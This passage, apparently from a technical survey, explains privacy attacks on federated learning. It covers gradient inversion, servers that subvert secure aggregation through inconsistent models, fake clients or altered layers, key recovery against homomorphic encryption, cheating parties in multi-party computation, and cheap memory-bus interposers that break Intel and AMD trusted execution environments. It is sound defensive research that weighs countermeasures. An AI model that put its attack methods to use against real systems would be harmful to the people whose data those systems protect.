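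The choice of model also affects recovery. ViT-B/16 cuts a photo into 196 patches and passes each through the same linear layer, so the update from one photo mixes 196 inputs, as a batch of 196 examples would. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi avoided this by attacking networks whose first layer takes the whole photo as a single input, and their success shows that images are not inherently safe. The two tests in the table also used different attacks, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the data.

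### Clipping, larger batches and more local steps

Clipping alone barely hinders these attacks, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one number. If a client halves its gradient, the earlier example becomes (0.5, −0.25, 0.75) and 0.25, and dividing the vector by 0.25 still gives (2, −1, 3). Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of the 128 film reviews with or without clipping.

Larger batches protect the data better. When the number of 16-token reviews rose from 128 to 512, the attack on Pythia-160M recovered only 42 (8%). With 512 reviews of 8 tokens, it still recovered 41–43%. It made little difference whether the extra reviews came from more clients or from larger batches.

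But a batch large enough to defeat one attack may not defeat another. DAGER's test fails once the batch has about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. For Pythia-160M, that is 768 tokens, or 48 texts of 16 tokens each, and Shrikanth and colleagues used much larger batches. The limit rises with model size, reaching 4,096 tokens, or 256 such texts, for GPT-J-6B.

More local steps make gradient matching harder because the server receives only the total change, not the intermediate models. The simplest attack, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient, can still work. For example, if a client takes two steps on the input (2, −1, 3), with bias gradients of 0.5 and 0.3, the weight gradients add up to (1.6, −0.8, 2.4) and the bias gradients to 0.8. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the input.

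For text, Shrikanth and colleagues found the same recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. This is surprising because their attack calculates gradients for the model as it was at the start of the round, and local training changes the model. The learning rates may have been too small for that change to affect recovery. Valadi and colleagues tested only one local step, the easiest case for the attacker, so their study doesn't show how much protection further steps add.

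### Noise and other defences

Noise disrupts the attacks. Suppose the client in the first example adds (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) to its weight gradients and −0.2 to its bias gradient. The server then divides (1.3, −0.9, 1.6) by 0.3 and gets about (4.3, −3, 5.3) instead of (2, −1, 3). Shrikanth and colleagues recovered none of the 128 film reviews at any noise level they tested.

The attack's verification step rejects sentences whose gradients deviate by more than about 0.5%, so even slight noise can make it fail. An attacker could accept less exact matches, so this result doesn't show that a little noise is enough protection. Bouros and Liavas report that *TIGER* (2026), another attack on text, is less affected by noise because it combines information from several layers.

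Noise provides a guarantee against any attack when the client also clips its gradients and calibrates the noise for differential privacy. If the server sees individual updates, the client has to use local differential privacy, even though it greatly reduces accuracy.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, try to calculate how far noise pushes a reconstruction from the original. Their minimum error is roughly

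clipping limit × noise scale × √(number of parameters) / l,

where l is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the input changes. They assume that every possible gradient, however noisy, corresponds exactly to some input. That is unrealistic for a model with far more parameters than the photo has pixel values. An attacker would look for the photo with the closest gradient, which can filter out much of the noise, so the formula does not limit the success of such an attack.

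Other defences are supported only by experiments. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, put gradient pruning in this group, along with noise that clients don't calibrate for privacy. Pruning deletes the values closest to zero in the update. If the client in the first example deletes the weight gradient of −0.5, the server recovers (2, 0, 3), which is still correct in two of three places. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* also tests freezing the word table. The update then no longer lists the client's words, but the gradients of other layers still depend on the text.

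## Experiments in which the server cheats secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's update inside a sum. A malicious server can still influence what goes into that sum, because it supplies the model each client trains and usually chooses which clients take part. In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Cleo held 5, 7 and 9. If the server can make Ben and Cleo submit 0, the protocol correctly returns a total of 5, which is Ann's number. The server can then try to reconstruct Ann's data from her update, as it could in plain federated learning.

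None of these attacks breaks the cryptography. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) points out that the security proofs assume nobody can tamper with honest clients' inputs. In federated learning the server can tamper with them, because each client calculates its update from the parameters the server sends. The attacks in that paper would work even against a perfect aggregation protocol.

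### Different models for different clients

Pasquini and colleagues exploit what they call model inconsistency, where the server sends different versions of the model to different clients in the same round. In their simplest attack, the target receives the real model and every other client receives a version that cannot learn.

The attack relies on ReLU units, whose gradient is zero when z is negative. If the server sets a unit's weights to 0 and its bias to −1, z is −1 for every input, so the unit's gradient is always zero. Disabling enough units this way makes a client's whole update zero, except for the last layer's biases, whatever data the client holds. If the server does this to every client except the target, the sum of all the updates is almost exactly the target's update.

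The attack also works when clients take several local steps and send back their trained parameters. For example, the server might send the value −1 for some parameter to 99 clients, who return it unchanged. If the total for all 100 clients is −98.6, the target's trained value is 0.4.

Adding more clients does not hide the target's update, because the other clients' updates are all zeros. The server can attack only one client per round this way, so isolating 1,000 clients would take 1,000 rounds. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed some photos from isolated updates using the gradient matching described earlier. Gradient matching has the same limits here, so an isolated update from a modern image model may still reveal little.

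The clients who receive the disabled model could easily notice that their gradients are zero. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier attack that tests whether the target has a particular photo. The server trains the model it sends to the target so that two chosen parameters get a nonzero gradient only if that photo is in the batch. In the model it sends to everyone else, it disables only those two parameters, so the rest of the model trains normally. If the summed gradient for the two parameters is nonzero, it must have come from the target, which means the target has the photo.

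The experiments tested the attack on ResNet-20, a small image network, using three public sets of photos and 50 target photos in each setting. Accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 photos and above 96% in the worst case. The attack never missed a target photo that was present, so all the errors were false alarms, often caused by similar photos. Since the target photo was present in half the tests, an accuracy of 99% means a false alarm in about 2% of the batches without it. If only one batch in 1,000 contained the photo, the server would get about 20 false alarms for every correct detection.

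### Checking that everyone received the same model

Clients can defeat the simplest version of the attack by leaving the round when their whole gradient is zero. The server then has too few participants to remove the target's masks. This check adds almost no overhead, but it does not catch the stealthier attack, because a few zeros are normal in an honest update.

A stronger remedy is for clients to compare short fingerprints of the models they received. Clients normally communicate only through the server, so each signs its fingerprint to stop the server from replacing it. This can add a round of messages, which is a problem when phones often disconnect. The clients also need a trustworthy source for one another's public keys.

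Another method avoids the extra messages by deriving the masks from the model. Pasquini and colleagues proposed a version of it, and *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol for many rounds of training, describes a similar one. Ann and Ben each calculate a mask from their shared secret and the fingerprint of the model they received. If the models match, both get 10, and the masks cancel because Ann adds hers and Ben subtracts his. If Ben's model is different, he might get 16, and the total is off by 6. With real masks, the error is effectively random for every parameter, so the server cannot recover the sum.

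This method also needs trustworthy public keys, and it fails when clients have good reasons to train different models. In asynchronous training, for example, slow phones may still be training an old version of the model while others train a newer one. Pasquini and colleagues considered that case an open problem.

In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), several intermediate servers each send every client a code for the model. A client stops participating if the codes don't match. This shifts some of the trust from the main server to the intermediate ones.

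The server can also tell clients different things about who dropped out, in order to obtain both kinds of mask that hide a client's number. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) prevents this by having clients sign the list of participants and check that everyone signed the same list.

### Fake clients that withhold their noise

A server can also isolate the target's update by filling the rest of the round with Sybils and subtracting their updates from the aggregate. Under distributed differential privacy, the target's update still contains noise, but only the small share that the target added.

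If 100 clients each add independent noise with variance 1 to every coordinate, the variances add up to 100, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10. If 99 of the clients are fake and add no noise, only the target's own noise remains, with a standard deviation of 1. If clipping limits each update to length 2 and δ is 10⁻⁵, the guarantee for that round weakens from an ε of about 0.7 to about 10.

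Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues tested this attack in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023). Making the fake clients prove that they added noise would not stop it, because the server could know that noise and subtract it too. By contrast, model inconsistency leaves the noise intact, because the other clients are honest and add their shares of noise even when their gradients are zero. In the example, the target would keep the full noise variance of 100, although the server would know that anything it learned came from the target.

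Boenisch and colleagues also altered the model's weights so that each unit in the first layer responded to few examples. The server then recovered the data by dividing weight gradients by bias gradients, as in the earlier attacks. With a batch of 100 photos, the same photo could appear alone in the gradients of up to 70 units. Each copy had different noise, so grouping and averaging similar copies made the photo clearer. The attack also recovered text from film reviews, emails and text messages, although the noise sometimes hid it.

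Clipping gave less protection than expected because it limits the length of a whole layer's gradient. The server can design the model so that a few units get large gradients and the rest get almost none. The layer's gradient then stays below the limit, and the data in those few units stands out from the noise.

Honest clients in the round made the attack harder. The researchers simulated rounds of 50 participants with 20 photos each and counted how many of the target's photos the server could separate from all the others. When the target was the only honest client, the server separated 87% of them according to the paper's table of results, or 95% according to its text. It separated 40% when there were ten honest clients, including the target, and none when there were 40. These figures don't show how many photos were recognisable, since even with no other honest clients the average signal-to-noise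 ratio was only 0.015 before any copies were averaged.

The main image experiments also used very little noise. The total noise was meant to have a standard deviation of a tenth of the clipping limit, which gives an ε of roughly 90 for a single round at δ = 10⁻⁵ even if every client is honest. With 100 clients, the target's share of the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 times the limit. If the total had been four times the limit, as in the earlier accounting example, the target's share would have been about 0.4 times the limit. The attack would still have removed most of the promised protection, but the photos would have been much harder to recover.

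### Registering real clients

Secure aggregation requires a minimum number of participants, but fake clients count towards it, so clients need some assurance that the others are real. Pasquini and colleagues say a public register of keys is enough to prevent simple Sybil attacks. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, disagrees, because a key lets a client send a message securely to the key's owner but does not show that the owner is trustworthy. Boenisch and colleagues add that the server could register its fake clients before training begins.

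Gilbert and Boenisch are right unless the registrar checks that each key belongs to a separate, real participant. Such checks are much easier for ten hospitals than for ten million phones. The clients must also trust the registrar, which Gilbert warns a server's operator could bribe, compromise or impersonate.

Letting clients decide when to participate makes it harder for the server to surround a target with Sybils, but the server can still add many of them to the pool, and training becomes more complicated. Biscotti, a decentralised system, selects participants partly by whether their past updates resembled those of others. Boenisch and colleagues caution that a dishonest client could submit good updates and still skip its other duties, such as adding noise.

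### Models that keep inputs apart inside the sum

A server can also send every client an altered model that lets it recover individual photos from the summed update. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) inserts a layer that sorts photos by a simple property such as brightness. One unit might respond to every photo with an average brightness above 0.3, and the next to every photo above 0.4. Suppose a batch contains one photo with a brightness of 0.35 and 50 photos brighter than 0.4. Both units' gradients include the 50 brighter photos, but only the first unit's gradient includes the darker one. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darker photo's contribution, and dividing the weight part of that difference by the bias part recovers the photo exactly.

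The method fails for photos in the same brightness range, so the server needs many units. Fowl and colleagues calculated that 156 units would be enough to recover more than half of a batch of 64 photos on average. The server must also estimate how bright the clients' photos tend to be, which it can do from a small number of similar photos.

Secure aggregation makes the batch larger but doesn't change how the attack works. With 100 clients and 64 photos each, the sum covers 6,400 photos, so the inserted layer has to be about 100 times as large as for one client. This works when clients send a single gradient but breaks down when they take several local steps, because the layer's parameters become so large that rounding erases the much smaller changes from training. In one test, the method recovered 8% of the photos with 15 clients and 1% with 30.

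*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) overcame this limit by giving each client its own place in the sum. If Ann's update is (5, 0, 0), Ben's is (0, 7, 0) and Cleo's is (0, 0, 9), the correct sum is (5, 7, 9), which reveals all three numbers and their owners. The server achieves this in a neural network by giving each client different image filters. Ann's filters pass her photos through one set of channels and output zero in all the others, while Ben's use another set, so the gradients for their photos end up in different parts of the update.

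The attack recovered 5,290 of 6,400 photos (83%) from the sum of 100 clients' updates in one round, even though each client had trained for five passes over its data. The best earlier combination of attacks recovered 50 photos. Rates were similar on two other image datasets. Zhao and colleagues counted a photo as recovered if it was reasonably similar to the original and had no other photo mixed into it. Some recovered photos had the wrong brightness because the server could not separate the bias gradients by client.

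Checking that all clients received the same model would stop this version of the attack. But Zhao and colleagues also tried sending every client the same model, with a larger inserted layer and adjusted parameters. This recovered only slightly fewer photos, although the server could no longer tell which client each photo came from.

Clients could inspect the model for suspicious layers. The attack adds about 80 million parameters for 100 clients, or about 160 million if every client gets the same model, which would be conspicuous in a small phone model. But most of the 80 million are zeros, which compress well, and large models may already contain similar layers. Fowl and colleagues note that a server can also shuffle the units and add decoys. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that a client should detect a manipulated model promptly and sit out the round. Boenisch and colleagues doubt that such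 detection can be fully reliable, because a client sees the model only occasionally and doesn't know what honest training on other people's data would have produced.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) applies the minimum group size to every number in the update. The server learns an entry of the sum only if a set minimum number of honest clients contributed to it. In the example with (5, 7, 9), only one client contributed to each entry, so the server would learn none of them. The protocol tolerates a malicious server as long as only a limited share of the clients, and of the parties who help decrypt the result, collude with it.

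The drawback is that the server and those parties learn which entries of each client's update are nonzero. For a language model with a table of words, this could reveal which words a person typed, the leak McMahan and colleagues noticed in 2016. The threshold alone also would not stop the brightness attack, because many clients' photos may activate the 0.3 and 0.4 units. Both entries could then pass the threshold, and the server could still subtract them.

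*Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes how a malicious server can alter model parameters to recover inputs to a classifier exactly, whatever the batch size. According to the paper, the attack could recover all the clients' data despite secure aggregation, given enough rounds, but not necessarily identify whose data it was. The paper leaves training with several local steps to future work.

*FedCVESA* (2026) has the server change the training objective as well. An extra term in the target's loss gradually writes chosen training examples into selected parameters, where the server reads them. The server combines those parameters differently from the rest so that averaging does not overwrite them. Standard secure aggregation returns only a sum, so the server would need a way to keep the target's values separate within it. The attack also requires client software that accepts a new training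 objective from the server, so an independent check of that software could prevent it.

### When the participants change between rounds

The server can also compare sums from different rounds, as it did when it subtracted Ann and Ben's sum of 12 from the total of 21 to get Cleo's value of 9. A minimum group size of two would not have prevented this.

In real training, a client's update changes from round to round because the model changes and the client often trains on different examples. In an attack that Lam and colleagues published in 2021, the server removes the first source of change by sending the same model every round. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the attack also requires clients to use the same data throughout and the server to have information about who took part in each round. The attack does not suit large phone networks, where most people participate only once, but a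 few hospitals that train together for months would be more exposed.

The server can prevent the leak by selecting clients so that no combination of sums isolates one client's value. For example, if Ann and Ben always take part together, the sums reveal only their combined value. But Ann then has to wait whenever Ben is offline. The clients must also either trust the server to follow the selection rule or check for themselves that it does.

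### Full local noise and public server code

Clients who don't trust anyone else can use local differential privacy, in which each client adds all the noise it needs for its own protection. In the example with 100 clients, each would add noise with variance 100 instead of 1. The target would then have full protection even among 99 fake clients, but if all 100 were honest, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum would be ten times as large as with shared noise. Clients would have to accept that loss of accuracy in every round, because they don't know when the server will attack.

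*Cutting Through Privacy* describes local differential privacy as the only robust defence its authors know of against the paper's attack. Gilbert also suggests that clients scale their noise to the number of participants, because much of the noise averages out. He aimed to defeat the reconstruction attacks known at the time, a weaker goal than a formal guarantee.

Even full local noise requires trust in the client's software. The company that runs the server usually writes that software too, and users can rarely inspect it. Boenisch and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish the code. They would prefer a cryptographic protocol that adds enough noise before the server sees the sum, but in 2023 they knew of none that worked for such large updates. Until one existed, they advised people to join only if they trusted the server or could add enough noise themselves.

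Developers can also publish the server's code in a public log and run it in a TEE, so that clients send updates only to a program that outsiders can examine. This would make it much harder to insert a hidden attack, but somebody has to read the code, and the clients must trust the hardware. The log also doesn't show whether the other clients are real. Boenisch and colleagues also suggest publishing every shared model so that the server cannot secretly alter one person's copy. Outsiders could then study all the intermediate models for leaks.

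### Evidence from live services

Pasquini, Boenisch, Zhao and their colleagues all tested their attacks on public datasets, not on a live service. The closest evidence from a live service concerns Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. According to Boenisch and colleagues, Google researchers added 189 devices they controlled to Gboard's federated training, alongside real users. The researchers did this for a study and did not steal anyone's data, but it showed that an operator can insert fake clients into a real system.

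A company's own employees could also carry out the attack. Boenisch and colleagues note that two or three employees are often enough to approve a code change. A small group could therefore run the attack in a few rounds and train honestly in the rest, so the finished model would still work well.

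## Attacks on encrypted computation and protected hardware

An attacker can often get past encryption without solving the mathematical problem behind it. In some homomorphic encryption schemes, one decrypted result can reveal the secret key. In multi-party computation, a party that lies can change the result or learn the other parties' inputs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built circuit boards for less than $1,000 that let someone with physical access to a server defeat the memory protection of Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments (TEEs).

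### How a shared result can reveal the key

Homomorphic schemes hide each number behind a small random error. In a toy version, the secret key is a single number s. To encrypt a number m, a client picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends a together with

b = a × s + m + e.

The key holder subtracts a × s from b and gets m + e, the message plus an error. Calculating on encrypted numbers makes the error grow, and after enough steps it can make the message unrecoverable. *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards* (Martindale, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes the two usual remedies, which are to reset the error with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping or to limit the number of steps in advance.

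Exact schemes keep the message and the error apart, for example by multiplying every message by 100 before adding the error, so that rounding to the nearest 100 removes it. CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, leaves the error in the result and treats it like the rounding error of ordinary decimal arithmetic. An encrypted 10 might decrypt to 10.03. Machine learning tolerates such small errors, and CKKS handles decimals efficiently, so it is popular for encrypted training.

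Li and Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021) that the errors left in decrypted results can reveal the secret key. Suppose the key s is 7, and a client scales 10.00 to 1,000 and encrypts it with a random number a = 12 and an error e = 3. Then b = as + 1,000 + e = 84 + 1,000 + 3 = 1,087, and the decrypted result is b − as = 1,003. A server that has the ciphertext (12, 1,087) and learns the result can subtract 1,003 from 1,087 to get 84, then divide by 12 to get the key, 7.

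With an exact scheme, the server would learn only the rounded 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 87, which is 12 × 7 plus an unknown error. Guessing the key from 87 is easy in this toy version. Real keys have thousands of numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large value. The scheme is protected by the difficulty of solving such equations when the errors are unknown.

Li and Micciancio recovered full secret keys for the CKKS encryption scheme from the main open-source libraries of the time, including HEAAN, Microsoft's SEAL, IBM's HElib and PALISADE, using ordinary calculations such as means and variances. The attack is passive, so an honest-but-curious server could carry it out if it sees the decrypted results.

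Federated learning can easily create the conditions for this attack. The server adds up the clients' encrypted updates, and the clients decrypt the average and return the new model to the server unencrypted. The server then has both the ciphertext and its decrypted value. If the attack recovers the key, the server can decrypt every individual update it has stored. The attack does not work if the clients never share decrypted results.

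### A stronger definition and its fixes

CKKS satisfies the usual definition of security, IND-CPA, which requires only that an attacker who never sees a decrypted result cannot tell encryptions of two chosen messages apart. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker can also request calculations and see the decrypted answers, provided that both messages would give the same correct answer. CKKS fails to meet this definition because its decrypted answers also contain the error.

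The usual fix is for the key holder to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) uses differential privacy to calculate how much noise is enough. Here the noise hides the encryption error instead of a person's record. More noise makes the result less precise, so developers are tempted to add as little as possible.

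*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding too little noise can let an attacker recover a key. The attack worked on the OpenFHE library, using one shared result, when developers set the noise by the typical size of the error instead of the largest possible size. OpenFHE and its predecessor PALISADE add noise during decryption. SEAL's documentation tells developers to keep decrypted results private, but the library does not protect those who ignore the warning.

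Exact schemes have a related weakness. In *Attacks Against the IND-CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) point out that rounding in these schemes occasionally fails, and that an attacker can make it fail more often. Suppose the attacker has an encryption of 0 with a = 12 and e = 3, so b is 87. Adding 16 copies gives an error of 48, which correctly rounds to 0, but adding 17 gives 51, which wrongly rounds to 100. The attacker now knows that e is between 50/17 and 50/16. The only whole number in that range is 3, and the key follows as before.

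The attack worked on OpenFHE's implementation of BFV, an exact scheme. The researchers simulated it for TFHE-rs, another library, because the real attack would have taken too much computation. The server also needs someone to decrypt its specially chosen sums and share the answers, which is less likely in federated training, where clients expect one average per round. Developers can prevent the attack by choosing settings that make rounding failures extremely rare, although these settings slow the calculation. TFHE-rs later lowered its default failure probability to 2⁻¹²⁸.

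### Altering a ciphertext

Anyone can change a homomorphically encrypted number without the key. If a server adds 500 to the b in the CKKS example, the ciphertext becomes (12, 1,587), which decrypts to 1,503, and the client reads 15.03 instead of 10.03. The altered ciphertext looks as random as the original. The server needs this ability to add updates together, so no homomorphic scheme can remove it entirely. A malicious server could use it to shift any parameter of the model.

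Digital signatures protect each client's ciphertext on its way to the server, but when the server adds the ciphertexts, the sum is a new ciphertext that no client has signed. Adding ciphertexts involves no randomness, so another server can repeat the addition and check that it gets the same total. For longer calculations, the server can attach a cryptographic proof that it performed the requested calculation, though this takes considerable computation.

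The server can also learn the key by altering the ciphertext. Suppose it ignores the clients' updates and returns the pair a = −1 and b = 0. The clients calculate 0 − (−1 × 7) = 7, which is their key. If they send this result back as the average, the server can decrypt everything encrypted under that key. Rounding doesn't prevent this, because the server can send a = −100 instead. Even a scheme that satisfies IND-CPA-D can fail here, since that definition covers only attackers who form their ciphertexts honestly.

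### When clients share one key

If all clients hold the same secret key, the server needs help from only one of them to read another client's update. It can send Ann's encrypted update to Ben, who decrypts it and reports that it is 5. Ann cannot notice, because the decryption happens on Ben's machine. If the server can register a fake client (a Sybil), it may not even need a willing accomplice, because the fake client receives the shared key like any other participant.

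Threshold encryption makes this harder by splitting the key. Ann, Ben and Cleo might hold shares of 4, 1 and 2, which add up to the key, 7. To decrypt a ciphertext with a = 12, each multiplies 12 by their share, and the three products add up to 84, the amount to subtract from b. But if Ann sends exactly 48, anyone can divide it by 12 and learn her share. Each client therefore has to add noise to its product, and too little noise creates the same kind of leak as in CKKS.

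The clients also need to check what they are decrypting. A malicious server could present Ann's ciphertext as the sum, and Ben and Cleo would help it read her update. The clients can prevent this by obtaining all the signed ciphertexts and checking the addition, but this requires more communication and is impractical for millions of phones.

### Parties that lie in multi-party computation

Multi-party protocols often assume that everyone follows the rules. A party that only listens learns nothing beyond its own input and the result, unless it colludes with enough others. The simplest attack for a party that breaks the rules is to corrupt the result. Suppose three servers hold 2, 3 and 4 as shares of the number 9. If the server with 4 uses 1,004 instead, the combined result is 1,009, and the other two can't detect the change.

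A dishonest party may also learn private data. Many two-party protocols use garbled circuits, which Martindale and colleagues explain. One party, the garbler, writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates, replaces each 0 and 1 with a random label, and encrypts each gate's table of outputs. The other party, the evaluator, gets the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, a protocol that keeps the garbler from learning which ones the evaluator chose. The evaluator then works through the circuit and sees only random labels.

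This also means that the evaluator cannot see what the circuit calculates. A dishonest garbler could build one that outputs the evaluator's private input instead of the agreed result. More subtly, the garbler could damage only the label that stands for a 1. The calculation then fails only if the evaluator's input was 1, so the garbler learns the input from whether the evaluator reports an error.

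To defend against cheating, the garbler can be required to send many copies of the circuit. The evaluator opens a random selection to check them and uses the others. A protocol that Lindell published in 2013 uses about 40 copies to reduce the chance of undetected cheating to roughly one in a trillion, so it takes about 40 times the garbling work of an unprotected protocol. Later protocols need much less work.

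Protocols based on shares use a secret check value to detect tampering. Suppose the check value is 11, and the servers hold shares of it but none of them knows it. For the value 9, they also hold shares of a tag, 9 × 11 = 99. A server that secretly adds 1,000 to the value would have to add 11,000 to the tag, which it can't do without knowing the check value. Real check values come from a range so large that guessing one is practically impossible. The servers check that the values and tags match before they reveal the result, and stop if they don't. The basic check shows that someone cheated but not who.

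Protection against lying parties takes the least extra work when most parties are honest. *Fast Large-Scale Honest-Majority MPC for Malicious Adversaries* (Chida, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that takes about twice as much work as a protocol without protection. When most parties may be dishonest, the extra work is usually far greater, because preparing the secret material for each multiplication takes much more cryptography. A cheater can then also learn the result and stop the protocol before the others learn it.

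### What encryption costs, and what developers leave out

The computing demands of full encryption have long kept developers from using it for training. CryptoNets, an early system that Martindale and colleagues describe, took 250 seconds for each run of a small digit classifier on encrypted images. Each run processed about 4,000 images together, allowing some 59,000 predictions an hour. Its developers trained the model on unencrypted data because encrypted training would have been at least ten times slower. Encryption can also enlarge the data, in one case from 1 MB to 16 GB.

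Encrypting only the values that hospitals exchange takes much less computation. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports measurements from a dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel at Istanbul Technical University. Yüksel divided about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals, which trained a shared model and combined their results under homomorphic encryption.

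| How the hospitals divided the data | Extra computation | Total, compared with no encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | about 30% | 1.3 times |
| Same patients, different measurements | about 450% | 5.5 times |
| The most complicated mixture | 1,200% | 13 times |

Diagnostic accuracy stayed between about 97% and 99.9%. Hospitals with different patients can each train on their own and send only an update, but hospitals that hold different facts about the same patients probably have to exchange encrypted values much more often. The percentages also depend on the model and the encryption settings, so they are a poor guide to the overhead for a large language model. The experiment protected only against an honest-but-curious server, and protecting against a malicious one would add overhead.

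Developers often reduce the overhead of encryption by encrypting less. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) encrypts only the parameters whose updates seem to reveal the most. This reduced the overhead about tenfold for ResNet-50, an image model with some 25 million parameters, and up to fortyfold for BERT, which has about 110 million. The server can read the other updates, so the protection depends on choosing the right parameters. In the simplest form of gradient inversion, an attacker can recover an input from the gradients of a single unit, so leaving those gradients unencrypted would expose the input.

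Developers can also speed up training by accepting weaker security. They may use CKKS without the added noise, tolerate more frequent rounding failures in an exact scheme, or choose a multi-party protocol that is secure only if every party follows it. Each choice gives attackers another opportunity. TEEs avoid most of the slowdown from encrypted computation, but their designers made a similar trade-off when they extended them to large servers.

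### Memory encryption, attestation and replay

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on a shared server. All three encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules.

Older SGX processors for personal computers also checked that nobody had altered or replaced the contents of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that this design supported at most 512 MB of protected memory. To reach 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to simpler encryption that leaves two weaknesses.

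The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the memory can't read a value directly but can tell when it recurs. If the attacker has seen which ciphertext stands for "yes" at an address and which for "no", they can read the answer stored there.

The processor also cannot check whether the data is current. Suppose a protected program stores a balance of 100 and later changes it to 20. In a replay attack, an attacker puts the old ciphertext back, and the processor reads 100 again because the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly.

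Both weaknesses matter for attestation, the signed statement of which program a TEE has loaded. On Intel's servers, a small protected program made by Intel holds a key for proving that the machine is genuine. That key is used to certify the other keys used to sign the statements customers check. Anyone who steals the machine's key can use it to forge a statement that customers will accept.

### Watching the memory bus

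The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 use an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used one to record the encrypted memory traffic of an SGX server with older DDR4 memory. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

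TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier researchers had put the price of the equipment needed at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, to direct the target data to the memory module being monitored.

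When the processor signs a statement, it processes a secret number in small pieces, each of which determines which entry it reads from a table in memory. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table, and later recognises which entries it reads. This reveals the secret number, from which the attacker can calculate the signing key. One signature was enough to extract an Intel attestation key.

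The key came from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign false SGX and TDX statements for any computer, even one with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the server's software does not hide the signals on the memory bus.

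### Changing what the memory contains

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only read it. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same location, so the attacker can reach protected memory through an address that looks harmless. KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros and says the attack broke protections from both Intel and AMD. On SGX, it let the attacker read and write protected memory at will.

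The address trick worked only on DDR4. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another method for DDR5. An interposer causes an error in a write command and blocks the warning that would normally reach the processor. The memory module discards the command and keeps its old contents, while the processor continues as if it had stored the new data. The parts cost $159, not counting development or assembly.

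On TDX, the researchers used the interposer to take over page tables, which determine what physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Trusted firmware normally clears a new table before use. When the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared, which give the attacker's own virtual machine access to any part of memory.

The researchers then tried to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the server's owner copy its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original settings, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. They also gave their own virtual machine the recorded identity of a trusted one, and the processor signed a valid statement for it.

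A DDRop attacker needs to visit the server only once, for a few minutes, and can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install the board, someone could hide it in equipment during delivery, or law enforcement could compel access. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

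| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Passive interposer from second-hand parts | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Active interposer, under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 | On SGX, read and write access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive interposer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
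| DDRop (2026) | Active interposer, $159 in parts | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | On TDX, access to other virtual machines and forged attestation |

### The manufacturers' replies

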